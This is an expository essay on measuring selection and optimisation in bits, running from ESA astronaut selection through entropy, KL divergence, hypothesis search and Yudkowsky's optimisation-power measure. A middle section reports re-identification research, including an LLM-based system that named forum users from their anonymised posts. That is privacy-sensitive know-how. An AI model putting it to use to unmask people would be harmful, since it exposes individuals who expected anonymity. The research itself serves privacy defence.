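# Selection filters and bits of optimisation: how much selection it takes to pin down one outcome

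## Bits, rarity and the baseline

Selection is any process that keeps some members of a pool and discards the others. Employers select among applicants, breeders select among animals, and statisticians select among hypotheses when they discard those that fail a test. The bit, a unit from information theory, measures how severe a selection is. One bit of selection halves the pool, two bits leave a quarter of it, and k bits leave one candidate in 2^k. Because the unit does not depend on what the candidates are, it can be used to compare a hiring round with a thousand generations of breeding. It also helps in judging whether a remarkable find took any selection at all, or whether the pool was so large that it was bound to contain one.

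The European Space Agency (ESA) ran a search of this kind in 2021 and 2022, its first astronaut recruitment in over a decade. It received 22,523 valid applications and invited 1,361 people to a day of tests. Just over 400 went on to a psychological assessment in Cologne (ESA, 2022). According to a member of the selection board, just over 50 remained after the medical tests and 25 reached the last interview (TEDAE, *Behind the scenes of ESA's Astronaut selection*). In November 2022 ESA presented 17 new astronaut candidates.

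| Stage | People left | Share of the previous group | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of documents | 1,361 | 1 in 16.5 | 4.0 |
| Day of cognitive and technical tests | about 400 | 1 in 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Psychological assessment and medical | about 50 | 1 in 8 | 3.0 |
| Panel interview | 25 | 1 in 2 | 1.0 |
| Interview with the Director General | 17 | 1 in 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Whole search | 17 | 1 in 1,325 | 10.4 |

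(One of the 17 came through a separate vacancy for an astronaut with a physical disability, which drew 257 further applications. However one treats that case, the total stays between 10.3 and 10.5 bits.)

These figures help show how much selection a goal needs, how much a process supplies, and when there is no need to assume any. If a mission needed the kind of person one meets once in a million, the search would need about 20 bits, so one worth 10.4 bits would almost certainly miss. Here the paperwork supplied more bits than any later stage, but the count measures only how many people a stage turned away, not whether they were the right ones. Someone among the 22,523 applicants has the fastest reflexes, and that person's reaction time may well look like a one-in-twenty-thousand rarity even if no stage of the search tested for it.

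### From shares to bits

A filter is a test applied to a pool of candidates, and its pass rate is the share of the pool that passes. The pass rate is also the probability that a candidate drawn at random will pass. The surprisal of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, which is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach p. An event with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and an event that is certain has a surprisal of 0 bits.

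Severity is measured with a logarithm because people want it to add up, while pass rates multiply. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* gives the example of a lottery with 131,115,984 losing combinations and one winner. A black box always beeps for the winner and beeps for a losing combination one time in four. If every combination is tested, on average 32,778,996 losers pass. A second box, which errs independently of the first, passes a quarter of those, leaving 8,194,749. Each box is a 2-bit filter, and together they make a 4-bit filter with a pass rate of 1/16.

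If a smooth measure of severity f adds across independent filters, so that f(pq) = f(p) + f(q) for filters with pass rates p and q, then f must be a multiple of the logarithm. Setting the severity of a one-in-two filter to 1 gives f(p) = log₂(1/p).

The same argument works for counting possibilities. Schneider, in a primer on information theory, joins a device that can produce three symbols to one that can produce two. The joint device can produce six combinations, and log 3 + log 2 = log 6. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave reasons for using logarithms that were closer to engineering. Adding one relay to a group doubles the number of states the group can take. Adding a second punched card to the first squares the number of possible contents, but most people feel that two cards should hold twice as much as one. Shannon credited the word "bit", short for binary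 digit, to the statistician J. W. Tukey.

The bits in the astronaut table add exactly, even if the stages overlap in what they test, because each pass rate is measured among the people who passed the previous stage. When every filter is measured on the original pool instead, the bits add exactly only if the filters are independent. The researcher John Wentworth measures filters this way in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, an essay on how to find very able collaborators. Half of all people have above-median skill in mathematics, so requiring it is worth one bit, and the same is true of writing. Requiring both is worth about two bits, and in practice somewhat less, because the two skills tend to go together.

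| Bits | One in | For example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | above the median in one skill |
| 5 | 32 | the top thirty-second of writers |
| 10 | 1,024 (about a thousand) | ten heads in a row; roughly the astronaut search |
| 20 | 1,048,576 (about a million) | Wentworth's guess at the biologist needed to engineer a manticore |
| 33 | 8,589,934,592 (about 8.6 billion) | roughly one person among everybody alive |

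Ten bits correspond to a factor of about a thousand, which makes most conversions easy to do in one's head. The last row is also a limit. Wentworth estimates that testing every person on Earth would yield at most about 34 bits, assuming a population of ten billion (the base-2 logarithm is about 33.2). The numbers look small only because the scale is logarithmic. Each further bit doubles the number of candidates a searcher should expect to examine to find one success.

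### Entropy: the average surprisal

Surprisal belongs to a single event. To describe a source that keeps producing events, such as a coin or a language, Shannon took the average, weighting each outcome's surprisal by how often the outcome occurs:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

The entropy of a source is the average number of bits its outcomes carry, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has two outcomes of 1 bit each, so its entropy is 1 bit per toss. If the coin is bent so that it lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits, tails carries log₂(1/0.1) = 3.322 bits, and the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits per toss. The entropy falls because tails, though it now carries more bits, happens too rarely to make up for the bits lost on heads.

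For a fixed number of outcomes, entropy is greatest when all are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Yudkowsky mentions a source whose four outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Its entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes.

Shannon also showed that his measure is the only one that meets three requirements. It should change continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it should increase with their number. Splitting a choice into two steps should leave the total unchanged when the second step is weighted by the probability that it is needed. His example is a choice among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Made in a single step, the choice gives 1.459 bits. It can also be made by tossing a fair coin and then, half the time, choosing between two outcomes at odds of 2 to 1. This gives 1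 bit plus half of 0.918 bits, which is the same total. Shannon did not rely on this proof, because he thought the definition's real justification lay in its uses.

A thousand tosses of the bent coin can produce 2^1000 possible sequences, but nearly all of the probability sits on the roughly 2^469 sequences with about 900 heads, which are roughly equally likely. In general, a long run of N symbols from a source with entropy H bits per symbol is like an even choice among 2^(HN) sequences. Entropy therefore gives the effective size of the pool being selected from when its members are not equally likely.

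### KL divergence: the distance from a baseline

Selection changes how often things turn up, so it is useful to have a measure of the change itself. Call the probabilities that would hold without any selection the baseline distribution, Q, and the probabilities that actually hold P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of the logarithm of their ratio, with the average taken over what actually happens:

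D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kullback–Leibler information* gives the same definition for continuous quantities, with an integral in place of the sum. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, S. Kullback and R. A. Leibler arrived at the measure through the statistical problem of telling two populations apart, and one of its older names is "information for discrimination".

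Suppose the baseline is a fair coin and the actual coin is bent, so that it lands heads 90% of the time. A head is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely with the bent coin as with the fair one, which is 0.85 bits. A tail is only a fifth as likely, which is −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.53 bits per toss. Each toss of the bent coin therefore gives, on average, 0.53 bits of evidence that it is bent rather than fair. Twenty tosses give about 10.6 bits, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1,600.

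The divergence depends on which of the two distributions is the baseline, so one always has to say which it is. With the bent coin as the baseline and a fair coin in actual use, the divergence is 0.74 bits. Because the order matters, the divergence is a distance only in a loose sense.

For a strict filter, which passes a share s of the baseline and keeps the survivors in their old proportions, the KL divergence equals the surprisal. Every surviving outcome becomes 1/s times as likely, so the logarithm of the ratio is log₂(1/s) for each of them, and the KL divergence, which is the average of these logarithms, is also log₂(1/s). Discarding all tails from a fair coin gives a divergence of 1 bit. The bent coin, which only makes tails rarer, gives about half a bit. The KL divergence can therefore also measure processes that change the odds without rejecting any outcome.

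### Every count is relative to a baseline

The number of bits assigned to an outcome depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a device that picks each character at random from the 26 letters and the space, each character has a surprisal of log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits, so an English sentence of 100 characters, including spaces, has 475 bits. Shannon printed a sample of such a device's output, beginning "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ", and then improved the device in stages.

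If we give each letter its ordinary frequency in English, an E, with probability .12, drops to 3.1 bits, while a W, with probability .02, rises to 5.6. A better baseline can therefore make a particular outcome more or less surprising. Shannon took account of patterns up to about eight letters long and estimated that the structure of English determines roughly half of what anyone writes, which brings the sentence down to about 240 bits. He later had people guess real texts letter by letter and arrived at bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, as Teahan and Cleary (1996) report in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*. Against that baseline, the sentence carries between about 60 and 130 bits.

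Recent work with language models, which assign a probability to each next piece of a text, gives a similar figure. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran 925 stories from Reddit through one such model and found an average surprisal of 2.56 nats per token. A nat, the unit based on natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits, and a token is a word or part of a word, typically three or four characters long. The average is therefore 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

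A figure obtained in this way is strictly an upper bound on the true entropy. If the probabilities used are slightly wrong, the average surprisal equals the true entropy plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the ones used. For example, someone who takes the bent coin for a fair one measures 1 bit per toss, of which 0.47 is the coin's entropy and 0.53 is the KL divergence.

Even "English" is too vague a baseline. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how the surprisal per character depends on how much of the text a model has already seen. For ordinary web pages, surprisal kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems stayed considerably harder to predict, and their surprisal did seem to level off. On average, then, a sentence deep inside a long document has fewer bits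 than one near the beginning. Quoting a figure to the nearest bit therefore requires specifying the kind of English and how much context comes before it.

The sentence's rarity depends on the baseline, so neither of these numbers is its real rarity. Picking that exact sentence out of random strings of letters would take 475 bits of selection, while picking it out of plausible English passages of the same length would take about 100. The gap, a factor of around 2^375, comes from starting with passages that already follow the patterns of English.

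This also applies to the astronauts. Their 10.4 bits are measured from the pool of applicants, who had already met ESA's entry requirements and chosen to apply. The same 17 people would be far rarer among all adults in the member states, and the extra bits would come from the entry requirements and from people's decisions about whether to apply.

The baseline can also include what the observer already knows. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair imagines space probes that land all over a foggy planet and then roll towards one another. An observer who expected them to stay where they landed will find this very improbable, but one who knows that the surface is full of craters will not. Altair thinks the choice of baseline depends on what one wants to measure against. Theorists disagree about which baseline suits which purpose, but two counts of bits are comparable only when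 they use the same baseline.

### Rarity as distance from the mean

Many qualities are measured as scores, and it then helps to express a score's rarity as its distance from the mean, usually in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference between the scores and their mean. For the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so 65 heads is three standard deviations above the mean.

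A quantity that sums many small independent contributions tends to follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, where a case's distance from the mean determines how rare it is. Half of all cases lie above the mean, so selecting for them takes 1 bit. About 16% lie more than one standard deviation above it (2.7 bits), 2.3% more than two (5.5 bits), and one in 741 more than three (9.5 bits). A selection of 10 bits reaches the cases more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, 20 bits those beyond 4.8, and 33 bits those beyond 6.3. On a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, these last three thresholds would be scores of about 146, 171 and 195.

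In a normal distribution, the first ten bits of selection move the threshold much further above the mean than the next ten do. Well above the mean, the share of cases beyond z standard deviations is close to e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). The number of bits therefore grows roughly as 0.72 z², so the distance grows only about as fast as the square root of the bits. Moving from the mean to one standard deviation above it takes 1.7 additional bits, while moving from four standard deviations to five takes 6.8.

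The accuracy of these conversions depends on how well the bell curve fits the tail in question. For the 100 tosses, 65 heads or more has an exact surprisal of 9.2 bits, and the curve gives 9.5, which is close enough for most purposes. The error can be much larger for real scores with more extreme cases than the curve predicts, and it usually grows further into the tail.

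## How much information singles out one outcome

Singling out one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, because each bit halves the pool. Suppose someone picks one of eight cards and truthfully answers yes-or-no questions about it. Asking whether the card is among the first four leaves four candidates, whatever the answer. A second question of the same kind leaves two, and a third leaves one. The base-2 logarithm of 8.2 billion, the number of people now alive, is 32.9, so 33 well-chosen questions are enough to identify any one of them.

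If some items are more likely than others, the best questions split the probability in half rather than the number of items. With Yudkowsky's four outcomes (50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%), the first question should be whether the most common one occurred. Half the time the answer is yes, and no more questions are needed. Otherwise, asking about the second outcome identifies the result in half of the remaining cases, and a third question separates the last two. The most common outcome therefore takes one question, the second takes two, and each of the last two takes three. These counts equal the outcomes' surprisals in bits.

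### The margin for error

In the card game, the questioner chooses each question so that it cuts the remaining pool in half. Descriptions of people and tests of hypotheses rarely divide a pool so exactly, and who else fits them is partly a matter of chance. Suppose the right person certainly fits a description worth k bits, and everyone else fits it with probability 1/2^k, independently of one another. Then in a pool of N people, about N/2^k others will fit it on average. With 33 bits and 8.2 billion people, that is 0.95 others. The actual number varies around this average, and the chance that no one else fits is e^(−0.95), or a little over 38%.

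| Bits | Others expected to fit | Chance that nobody else fits | Chance that one person, picked blindly and found to fit, is the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.6 | 0.05% | 12% |
| 33 | 0.95 | 38% | 51% |
| 36 | 0.12 | 89% | 89% |
| 40 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The last column follows the reasoning Yudkowsky applies to his lottery in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*. There are about 2^27 combinations, but 27 bits of evidence for a ticket give only even odds that it is the winner, because one losing ticket will on average pass the same tests. With 28 bits the odds are 2 to 1, and it takes 34 to bring the chance of error below 1%. A player who stops at ten boxes, which together are wrong about once in a million times, has forgotten that around 125 losing tickets would get through as well. (One commenter worked out that a player who tests every ticket and then buys one of those that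 passed does better than even with 27 bits, winning 63% of the time. In over a third of cases the winner is the only ticket left.)

For small errors, the number of bits needed is

k ≈ log₂ N + log₂(1/error)

Limiting the chance of error to 1% takes 6.6 bits on top of log₂ N, and limiting it to one in a thousand takes 10 bits on top, however large the pool is. Picking out one living person with 99% confidence therefore takes 39.6 bits. These figures apply when the right person is certain to be in the pool. If the chance that the culprit lives in the town is only one in eight, the police need another 3 bits.

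Some of the confusion about the margin comes from the word "bit", which Yudkowsky uses for two quantities, as Alex Mennen pointed out in a comment on the lottery essay. Learning for certain that an outcome of probability 1/8 has happened gives 3 bits. Evidence that is eight times as likely if the outcome happened as if it did not also gives 3 bits, but it raises the probability only from 1/8 to 8/15.

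### Postcode, birth date and sex

Studies of re-identification, which means putting a name to an anonymous record, let us check this arithmetic on real populations. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of Americans, or 216 million out of 248 million, were the only person with their combination of ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. For twenty dollars, she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave those three facts next to each voter's name. Hospital records that states released without names often contained the same three facts, so anyone could try to match them to names on the voter list.

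Sweeney compared the number of people of a given age group in each ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. People aged 19 to 24 have 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 possible combinations. If no more than 4,380 people of that age lived in the ZIP code, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if more did, she counted none. This overestimates how many people are unique in the smaller groups. If 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of them will have a unique one.

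Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used finer data from the 2000 census, which gave the number of men and women of each single year of age in 33,233 postal areas. Golle assumed that births are spread evenly over the year. A person who shares sex, birth year and area with n − 1 others then has a (364/365)^(n−1) chance of sharing a birthday with none of them.

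| What is known besides sex | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% unique | 0.0% unique |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Golle's figure for 1990 was 61%, compared with Sweeney's 87%. He could not explain the difference but suspected that it came partly from the coarse age groups in the 1990 data. Sweeney's way of counting probably accounts for much of it, and AboutMyInfo's page *How unique am I?* gives her figure as "at most 87 percent".

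Golle's results fit the rule for the margin quite well. The typical American under 50 shares a sex, birth year and ZIP code with a group of about 200 people, so singling that person out takes another 7.6 bits. A birthday supplies log₂ 365 = 8.5 bits. The surplus of 0.9 bits leaves 0.55 others on average, which gives a 58% chance of being unique. The rule also explains why uniqueness jumps from 4% to 63% when the day of the month is added. Without the day, most people are several bits short of being unique, and the day adds about five bits.

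The same facts single out a larger share of people when the pool is smaller. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), 44% of Americans are unique within their census block by sex and year of age alone, and the share is over 95% in blocks with fewer than ten residents.

Privacy rules can work by removing identifying bits. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (2013) describes the US "Safe Harbor" provision, which allows only the year of a date and the first three digits of a ZIP code, provided more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. Removing the day and month alone takes away 8.5 bits. For this reason, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objected in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* to treating the famous re-identifications as proof that anonymising data is hopeless.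 It argued that no expert would call a public file with full birth dates, ZIP codes and sexes anonymised.

A person can also be the only one in the country with a certain combination of facts and still be missing from the list that would supply the name. The forum was responding to an experiment by Sweeney on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish genetic and medical information about themselves. *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name (A Re-identification Experiment)* (2013) searched voter lists and other public records for matches to 579 public profiles that gave all three facts, and counted the cases in which exactly one name came up. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* reports that 30% of participants were identified this way. This is far below 63% partly because the voter data covered only an estimated 72% of voters.

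### Why overlapping facts add fewer bits

Adding up the separate surprisals of a set of facts usually overstates how identifying they are together. ZIP code, sex and birth date allow over 3 billion combinations, by the Future of Privacy Forum's count. If all were equally likely, the three facts would supply 31.5 bits, and 92% of the 1990 population would have been unique. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook adds separate figures for the three facts and gets 29.7 bits, which would make about 75% of that population unique. Golle's figure for 1990 was 61%.

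Part of the shortfall arises because people are unevenly spread, and an average doesn't show how crowded some places are. By Golle's count, a 21-year-old man at Camp Pendleton in California shares his sex, age and ZIP code with 4,099 others, so finding him takes another 12 bits. Hampshire, Illinois, reportedly had only two black women, according to Sweeney, so one more bit would tell them apart.

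The other part is overlap. As in the astronaut table, the second fact has to be measured among the people who fit the first. In Sweeney's census data, 9.1% of Americans were aged 19 to 24, so learning that someone is in that group gives 3.5 bits. In ZIP code 11794, which is the State University of New York at Stony Brook, 4,666 of the 5,418 residents were in that age group. Once the ZIP code is known, the age group adds only 0.2 bits, so adding the two surprisals would count the other 3.3 bits twice.

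Occasionally a second fact provides more information because of the first. Knowing that someone is under 65 gives about 0.2 bits across the whole country. But the Chicago ZIP code 60602 consisted mainly of a retirement community, and fewer than 12 people under 65 lived there. The same fact nearly identifies someone in that ZIP code. Averaged over the whole population, though, overlap between facts can only lower the total information they provide.

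### Movements and writing

A few records of where a person has been can supply enough bits to single them out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites *Unique in the crowd* (de Montjoye and colleagues, 2013), in which four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research Using Mobile Phone* reports a lower figure for Shenzhen, where four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers and further points raised this only to about 80%. Further points probably add less partly because they overlap with earlier ones, since somebody who was at home on Monday night is likely to be there on Tuesday night too. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* mentions work by Zang and colleagues in which the two phone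 masts a person used most, probably those near home and work, could identify up to 35% of users if their addresses were available.

Searching a country of 64 million people instead of a city of one million adds only 6 bits to the information needed to identify someone, so a larger crowd gives less protection than one might expect. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* gives a lower bound of 22% for the risk, even when locations are accurate only to about a square kilometre and an hour, compared with the 5% that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

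Older methods of matching people across websites needed structured data such as film ratings. They gave more weight to rare films than to popular ones, which is consistent with the higher surprisal of rare choices. Lermen and colleagues used large language models, which can work from ordinary writing. Their first experiment covered 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They had a model remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of what remained to a program that could search the web. The program correctly named 226 of the 338 users, and 90% of the names it proposed were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

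A second experiment shows the effect of pool size. Starting from a LinkedIn profile, the system had to find the same person's account among a set of Hacker News accounts, and it could decline to answer. With the threshold set so that 90% of its answers were correct, it found 68.3% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The larger pool is about 6.5 doublings bigger, so each doubling lowered the share of people found by roughly two percentage points. We would expect this if people's posts differ widely in how many bits they reveal. Each doubling requires one more bit, so only the people who were just above the threshold drop out.

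The researchers also split each film fan's Reddit posts into two sets and tried to match them again. They matched 3.1% of the people whose two sets had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common. In another test, on Reddit histories split by date, they calculated what would happen if only one search in 10,000 had a correct match. By the rule above, this should require about 13 more bits. The system would still find about 9% of the people who had a match, again with 90% of its answers correct, so some people evidently give away far more information than is needed to identify them.

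These rates would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to a professional profile is not hiding their identity, and two halves of one person's history resemble each other more than a public and a secret account would.

### Locating a hypothesis

The same arithmetic applies when the candidates are hypotheses. In Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance*, there are 100 million hypotheses, and it takes about 27 bits of evidence to make the correct one more likely than not. A test that a false hypothesis passes one time in a million provides only 20 bits, which leaves about a hundred candidates.

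Most of this evidence is needed before there is a particular hypothesis to test. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Narrowing them down to ten takes 27 bits, and 4 more give better than even odds of picking the right one, so about seven-eighths of the evidence goes into producing the shortlist.

He illustrates the mistake of skipping this step with a murder in a town of a million people. The police have no clues, but a detective suggests considering Mortimer Snodgrass, and two colleagues suggest people they dislike. The three suspects happen to have brown, black and blonde hair. When a witness reports that the killer had brown hair, the police conclude that it was Snodgrass. The report does single him out among the three suspects, but if half the town has brown hair, it provides only 1 bit of information and leaves half a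 million people. The police needed about 20 bits just to reach even odds, and they did most of that narrowing when they listed three suspects without evidence.

Yudkowsky uses the argument to defend Einstein, who was asked in 1919 what he would do if observations of an eclipse contradicted general relativity. Einstein replied that the theory was correct anyway. Yudkowsky argues that this was less arrogant than it sounds, because to find the right equations Einstein must already have had enough evidence to single them out from the alternatives. If that took 29.3 bits, it would be an odd coincidence for him to have had only 29.5, enough to think of the theory but not enough to be confident in it.

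I don't think the defence fully works.

 

Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein may have worked the same way and been lucky. Suppose one kind of theorist has 20 bits of evidence and guesses among the hundred or so hypotheses that remain, while another kind has 30 bits. The first will be right about 1% of the time and the second about 91%. The better-informed theorist is therefore about 90 times as likely to be right, but if guessers outnumber well-informed theorists by 90 to 1, a theorist who turns out to be right is equally likely to be either kind. Einstein also took a less direct path than the argument suggests. He spent more than a year on a wrong track, and returned to the right one partly because his calculations didn't match Mercury's orbit.

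Large amounts of evidence can be easy to get. Learning a stranger's name gives you about 20 bits if one person in a million has that name. In a discussion of Xu's essay *strong evidence is common*, Marcello Herreshoff observed that likelihood ratios this large are much more common where they make an improbable hypothesis worth considering at all. In the same discussion, Satvik Beri warned that people become overconfident when they add up many small pieces of information and ignore the correlations between them. This applies to hypotheses as much as to ZIP codes. For example, three newspapers that rely on the same witness don't provide three times as much evidence as one.

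### When nobody can count the hypotheses

The residents of a town or the tickets in a lottery can be counted, but there is no agreed list of possible theories. One reader of the lottery essay objected that the number of wrong theories can be made infinite, which would make log₂ N meaningless.

Singling out one hypothesis can take a finite amount of information even when there are infinitely many, because they need not be equally likely. If the first has a prior probability (its probability before the evidence) of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the probabilities of the whole infinite list add up to 1. The twentieth hypothesis then has a surprisal of 20 bits, which replaces log₂ N as the amount of information needed to single it out.

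It is harder to say where the prior comes from. Yudkowsky ties it to complexity, so that a hypothesis needs roughly as many bits of evidence as it takes to state. But the length of a statement depends on the language. General relativity takes fewer bits to state in a language that has a word for the curvature of spacetime than in one that has to build the idea up from arithmetic. So nobody can measure the theory's complexity as 29.3 bits, a number Yudkowsky offers only as a supposition.

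Disagreements about priors can still be measured in bits. If one person gives a hypothesis odds a thousand times lower than another does, the first needs about 10 more bits of evidence to reach the same confidence. Evidence that both interpret the same way shifts their odds by the same number of bits. They may interpret it differently, but an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that scientists who disagree significantly about how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence must understand the hypothesis itself differently. They can try to settle that dispute by spelling out what the hypothesis predicts.

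People can also often find a minimum size for the pool without agreeing on its full size. A formula with three adjustable constants, each given to three digits, has a billion versions. If they all seemed about equally plausible beforehand, finding the right one takes about 30 bits, even if nobody considers a different formula.

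## Measuring how far an outcome has been optimised

Finding one particular person takes an exact match, but most goals are less exact. A traveller in a hurry to reach the airport will accept any fast route, and a chess player will accept any winning position. For goals like these, one can ask how likely a random outcome was to be at least as good as the one achieved.

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the answer into a number of bits. The calculation needs a baseline distribution over the possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them from worst to best and allows ties. The optimisation power of an outcome x is then

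OP(x) = log₂(1 / baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process brings about the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the baseline probability is 1/4 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. The worst would score 0, because every outcome is at least as good as it.

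The score equals the strength, in bits, of the strictest filter that the outcome could pass, if the filter ranks candidates by the same ordering. It doesn't count details that don't affect an outcome's rank. For example, selecting the exact 100-character English sentence from random typing takes 475 bits. But if 2^100 other strings would have pleased the writer just as much, the writer has achieved only about 375 bits of optimisation.

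Yudkowsky illustrates this with a switch that will either save the world or destroy it. Someone who forces the switch to the right position without knowing how it is already set gains 1 bit. The second law of thermodynamics requires that setting the switch release a bit of disorder somewhere else, for instance as a photon of waste heat. Nobody's preferences depend on the photon, so the disorder doesn't count against the gain. If people cared equally about the state of every particle, there would be nowhere harmless to put the disorder, and optimisation would be impossible.

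*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) scores an action with an uncertain result by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action that leads to the best of the eight outcomes half the time and to the fourth best otherwise scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits.

### What chance alone scores

An outcome can have a positive score even if nothing optimised it. If a value is drawn at random from a continuous baseline, where ties never occur, the share s of the baseline that does at least as well is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The average score, log₂(1/s) averaged over all shares, is then 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Half of all unoptimised draws score at least 1 bit, a quarter at least 2, and one in 1,024 at least 10.

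When there are only a few possible outcomes, a random outcome scores lower on average. The average is 1.09 bits with eight equally likely outcomes and half a bit with two. Altair's *Draft* mentions in a footnote that a random state has an even chance of scoring above one bit. He was unsure how he felt about this, since it seemed to him that an average state should score zero.

He solves this by looking mainly at changes. He calls the score defined above absolute optimisation, and the difference between the scores of two states relative optimisation. Moving from the fourth best of eight outcomes to the second best scores 1 bit, staying in place scores 0, and moving down the ranking gives a negative score. This removes the average contribution of chance but not the scatter, so two independent random draws from a continuous baseline still differ by 1.44 bits on average.

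Chance can contribute much more to a score when people add up the scores of separate tasks. In a 2012 critique of the measure, Stuart Armstrong noted that the bits of independent tasks add. A system whose results fall in the best quarter of the possibilities on one task and the best eighth on another has hit 1/32 of the combinations, for 2 + 3 = 5 bits. This holds if only combinations at least as good on both tasks count, but people often judge the tasks as a whole. Suppose someone who wants as many heads as possible tosses a coin three times and gets two heads and a tail. Scored separately, each head is worth 1 bit and the tail nothing, for a total of 2 bits. But half of all sets of three tosses contain at least two heads, so the result as a whole is worth only 1 bit. Over 100 fair tosses, the separate scores add up to 50 bits on average, while the score for the total number of heads averages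 about 1.3 bits.

### Taking the optimiser out of the baseline

The baseline should describe what would happen if nothing were optimising, but it is not always clear how to construct it. *Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) discusses an essay in which Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict a single turn. A natural baseline is a car that turns at random at every junction, which would be very unlikely to reach the airport on time.

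Demski points out that this baseline does not match what Yudkowsky believes. Yudkowsky already believes his friend is competent, so he expects to arrive whichever way the car turns. To get the baseline of a car turning at random, he has to forget that somebody is steering towards the airport but still remember the streets, the traffic and how cars work. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would have to find the agent first. If so, the measure can be used to check a suspected optimiser after the fact, but not to find one.

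Armstrong had raised a related problem. An outcome is a state of the whole world, including whether the optimising system exists. If the system always brings about the second best of eight outcomes, the other seven never happen in a world that contains it. To call its achievement a one-in-four event, one has to match each world that contains the system to an otherwise identical world without it. A powerful system may change so much that it is hard to say which worlds match.

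One commenter on Demski's essay replied that people do this all the time. We judge how competent a friend is by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. Someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses knows at once that unplanned growth would not produce that view. Demski agreed that people can do this but doubted that it has a satisfying mathematical version that doesn't rely on some way of detecting agents. The commenter's reply seems good enough for a driver or a housing estate, where the boundary of the optimiser is fairly obvious, but it helps less with an economy or an ecosystem.

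A careless baseline can also produce any score one likes. Armstrong, crediting Tim Tyler, describes a machine that prints a whole number, with smaller numbers ranked as better. The machine prints 0. If the printer is limited to ten digits, there are ten billion possible numbers, and counting them all equally gives the machine 33 bits. A twenty-digit printer raises this to 66, though the task is no harder. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader suggested including countless ways the laws of physics might break among the possible outcomes. Any process that left those laws intact would then look like a very powerful optimiser.

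These examples count conceivable outcomes, but outcomes should be weighted by probability. Nobody expects the laws of physics to break tomorrow, so the outcomes added to the list should get almost no weight. The printer example also needs a baseline, such as what the printer would print without its goal. The extra digits matter only if the printer would have used them without the goal. But someone has to decide what is left of the printer once its goal is removed, which raises Demski's problem again.

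Demski proposes a test that needs no such removal. Suppose Alice is about to choose an action to achieve some goal. If she would copy Bob's choice on learning it, whatever it was, then she regards Bob as an optimiser for that goal. Demski calls this endorsement, and Alice can apply it using her real beliefs. She needs to know that Bob's decisions are a better guide than her own, but not how he reaches them.

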